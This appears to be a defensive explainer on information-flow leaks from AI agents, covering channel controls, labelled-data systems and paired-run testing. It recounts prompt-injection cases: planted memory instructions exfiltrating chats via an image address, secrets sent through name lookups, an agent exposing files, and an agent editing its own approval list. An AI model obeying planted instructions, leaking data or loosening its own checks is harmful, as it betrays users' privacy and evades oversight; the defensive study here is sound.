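| Memory | Anything saved from earlier sessions | Later correspondents, and other users if they share it | Unlimited | Until deletion |

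Name lookups are easy to overlook because they happen before a program connects to a website. The program first asks a name server to translate the site's name into a numerical address. That query can reach a server run by the domain's owner, even if a firewall then blocks the connection.

### A decision for each channel

Often the simplest control is to limit the private data that can affect a channel. To answer a meeting request, the assistant only needs to know whether an hour is free. If it can read only the email it is answering and a calendar that shows "free" or "taken", neither the door code nor the word "clinic" can affect its reply. The worker still agrees to reveal free hours, a deliberate and authorised release called declassification.

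| Channel | Control | Owner | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message content | Three approved replies: accept, propose another day, or "I can't confirm that time" | Scheduling team | Meter: ten automatic answers a week, at most 15.8 bits about free hours |
| Recipient | Reply only to the sender | Mail administrator | Fix: no choice remains |
| Errors | Send "I can't confirm that time" after any failure | Scheduling team | Fix: already counted in the reply |
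| Retries | Repeat the calendar lookup but never the page visit | Web-tool developer | Remove |
| Timing | Reply exactly two minutes after the email arrives, using "I can't confirm that time" if no answer is ready | Mail administrator | Fix: already counted in the reply |
| Order | Choose the links and their order before reading the calendar | Web-tool developer | Fix |
| Name lookups | Let a separate proxy look up approved sites only | Network team | Remove for all other names |
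| Logs | Restrict access to five named staff and delete entries after 30 days | Security team | Accept: full text, for those five people only |
| Billing | Round the bill to one of eight price bands | Finance team | Accept: 3 bits a month |
| Approval prompts | Show them only to the worker and keep the two-minute rule | Scheduling team | Accept: the worker may already read the data |
| Shared caches | Require a separate cache for each user | Supplier manager | Remove between users |
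| Memory | Start each meeting request with an empty memory | Scheduling team | Remove |

Limiting message content makes the assistant less useful. A working week of five eight-hour days has 40 hours, each free or taken, so the calendar holds at most 40 bits about availability. If the assistant answered all 25 weekly requests, its three possible replies could carry 25 × log₂ 3 = 39.6 bits, and the meter would restrict almost nothing. A limit of ten answers reduces this to 15.8 bits, but the worker must then handle the other 15 requests personally. Because outsiders can pool what they learn, the operator has to count answers to all senders together, which would let a stranger use up the week's allowance with ten emails. Many workers would sensibly let correspondents learn their free hours and save strict limits for other data.

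### Keeping the list outside the agent's control

A written inventory doesn't stop an agent from using a path it omits. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes software that sits between an agent and its tools and enforces a registry of recipients, or sinks. The operator's software maintains the registry, so the model cannot declare a web address trustworthy. Each entry specifies how much to trust a recipient and the most sensitive data it may receive. By default, a recipient without an entry is untrusted and may receive only data of normal sensitivity.

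An action's declaration must list every recipient the action reaches. For a page visit, these could be the website, the proxy and the name server. The software can then check the "who observes it" column, although somebody still has to know that the name server receives data.

For some sensitive messages, the system asks a person for a one-time release, which covers one exact message to one recipient. The system does not reuse the release after a crash, even if nobody can tell whether the message went out. But a person who approves the Friday reply sees only that reply, not that the assistant would have accepted Thursday if the calendar had been different. Zhang does not claim noninterference for the system.

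Zhang also warns that the system's count of model calls may differ from the number of requests actually sent and from the supplier's bill, because one logged call can include several attempts. An operator who relied on such a count for the retries and billing rows could underestimate what the supplier sees.

### Leaks across sessions

An assistant can reasonably handle meeting requests with an empty memory, but many users want it to remember earlier work. A stored note can then reveal private data weeks later, and a stored instruction can keep an attack going. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses a case in which a malicious document or website planted instructions in the long-term memory of ChatGPT's Mac app. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server by hiding them in the address of an invisible image.

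Labels need to survive as long as the data does. In Agent libOS, data keeps its labels when one process passes it to another. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, do the same for results that an agent saves between requests. Their system works in four steps:

1. The model writes a complete plan before any tool runs. It sees descriptions of saved results but not their contents.
2. A checker follows confidentiality and integrity labels through the plan. If the plan retrieves a saved result, the result's original label comes back with it.
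3. If the plan breaks a rule on what a tool may receive, the system rejects it without giving the model another try.
4. Otherwise the system carries out the plan exactly and saves the results with their labels.

The checker also covers implicit flows. If a plan opens the directions page only when a saved note mentions a clinic, the request inherits the note's label, and the checker rejects the plan if the website isn't allowed to receive data with that label. FIDES would allow the visit under its confidentiality policy. Rejecting the plan without a retry also keeps the agent from learning from repeated refusals.

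These checks reduced task completion on AgentDojo from 53.0% to 29.0%, and from 62.5% to 35.3% on a version with several linked requests. Attacks succeeded in none of the ordinary tests and 0.2% of the linked ones. Girrens and Wang attribute most of the lost tasks to integrity checks, so these figures do not measure how much confidentiality checks alone would reduce completion.

A small leak may remain because the system saves results only after a request succeeds. The descriptions available to the next plan can therefore show that an earlier request failed, and the published design does not appear to label that information. If the failure depended on private data, a later plan could reveal something about that data.

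### Paths that deployed systems missed

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven attacks on real agents and finds an information-flow failure in every one. The researchers selected the cases, so they do not show how common such failures are. They do show which paths a reasonable inventory might leave out:

- *Name lookups.* Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for approval before running many commands that could contact unknown servers. It exempted a command for testing network connections, and that command's name lookups could carry secrets to an attacker.
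- *Incoming connections.* The coding agent Devin had a tool that made local programs reachable from the internet. An attacker could make it expose the agent's files to outside visitors.
- *The controls themselves.* Sourcegraph's coding agent Amp could edit its own settings, including the list of commands that it could run without approval.

In the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, agents in supposedly isolated runs were able to communicate through a service they shared.

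Each missed path belonged to a feature with an ordinary purpose. An operator who lists tools by purpose will record that one command tests connections and another previews a program, but can miss these paths. It is safer to run every tool in a test environment and record everything it contacts, changes or makes reachable. The operator should also keep the inventory and its settings where the agent cannot edit them.

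### What network logs can show

*Silent Egress* shows the value of recording what leaves the system. Lan and colleagues counted an attack as successful if a request reached the attacker's server, whatever the agent told the user. They tested 16 combinations of hiding place, delivery route and sending method 30 times each, and requests arrived in 423 of the 480 runs. None arrived in 120 control runs with harmless pages, which is good evidence that the malicious pages caused the requests. However, zero requests in 120 runs is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 2.5%, at 95% confidence.

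An allowlist can block an agent's requests without making the model safe. In 30 logged runs with an allowlist, the agent tried to contact the attacker every time, and the allowlist blocked every attempt. Stricter prompt instructions still let requests through in 67% of runs. Operators should log blocked requests too, because they show that the agent is following someone else's instructions.

The results for secrets split across several requests are less reliable. Lan and colleagues report that sensitive text appeared in the first request in 26.3% of runs, but in the first three requests in only 15.8%. By their definition, the second figure cannot be lower than the first.

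The study tested only web requests on one small model and left out name lookups and timing. Its control runs changed the web page but kept the secret in place, so the comparison shows whether the page took control of the agent. To test whether the agent's behaviour depends on private data, a tester has to keep the page the same and change the data.

### Testing with paired runs

A paired-run test applies the idea of noninterference to a working system. The tester prepares two calendars that differ only in the secret. In both, Thursday at three is taken, once by a clinic appointment and once by a team meeting. An empty hour would be a poor comparison because the worker has agreed to reveal whether the hour is free. The test then has five steps:

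1. Restore the same mailbox, memory and settings before each run, clear the caches and send the same email.
2. Alternate between the calendars in random order, so that a busy period at the model supplier affects both equally.
3. Record everything that each observer in the inventory can see, including replies, arrival times, website and name-server logs, packet sizes, bills and prompts.
4. Repeat the pair many times, because a model's behaviour varies from run to run.
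5. Train a classifier on half the runs to recognise the calendar from these records, then test it on the other half.

With equal numbers of runs, guessing gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy clearly above that indicates a leak, even if the signal is a combination of timing and order that no single row would show. To detect leaks across sessions, each run should include a sequence of emails, and the agent should keep its memory between them. Some of the emails should come from testers who know the defences and try to get around them.

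The test itself also needs checking. If both groups use the same calendar, the classifier's accuracy should stay near 50%. If the tester adds a short delay to one group's replies after they leave the release schedule, accuracy should rise.

Weak signals take many runs to find. Suppose a clinic appointment in the calendar raises the chance of a page visit from 10% to 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs nearly 700 runs with the appointment and nearly 700 without it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists measuring influence by changing inputs as an open research problem, so operators cannot yet rely on a standard procedure.

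### What a null result cannot prove

If the classifier is right in exactly 500 of 1,000 test runs, its true accuracy could still be as high as about 53%, at 95% confidence. An outsider who combined about 1,170 independent readings, each 53% accurate, would be right 98% of the time. At five emails a day, collecting that many would take nearly eight months. A null result therefore gives useful protection when the operator also limits repetition or changes the secret regularly, but a permanent secret may stay exposed long enough for an outsider to collect the readings.

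A different classifier might also find a pattern that this one missed. The result covers only the secrets, emails and model version in the test. The assistant might treat a clinic appointment and a team meeting alike but react differently to a court date, or an attacker's email might contain a condition that nobody tested. Noninterference must hold for every pair of secrets and every input, which no finite set of runs can cover.

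The records may also omit something an outsider can see. In *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to search Apple's iOS documentation for measurements that an ordinary app could make, then checked the suggestions on real phones. They found 39 previously unreported measurements. Using all the channels, their system identified the open app from among 100 with 98.1% accuracy and the website being visited from among 100 with 96.7% accuracy. Without the channels known from earlier iOS studies, accuracy was still 95.0% for apps and 90.1% for websites.

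The experiment was on phones, and nobody has done an equivalent search for agents. But it shows that closing every listed channel can leave most of the leak in place. An operator should record what each paired-run test covered, and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model or a developer adds a tool.
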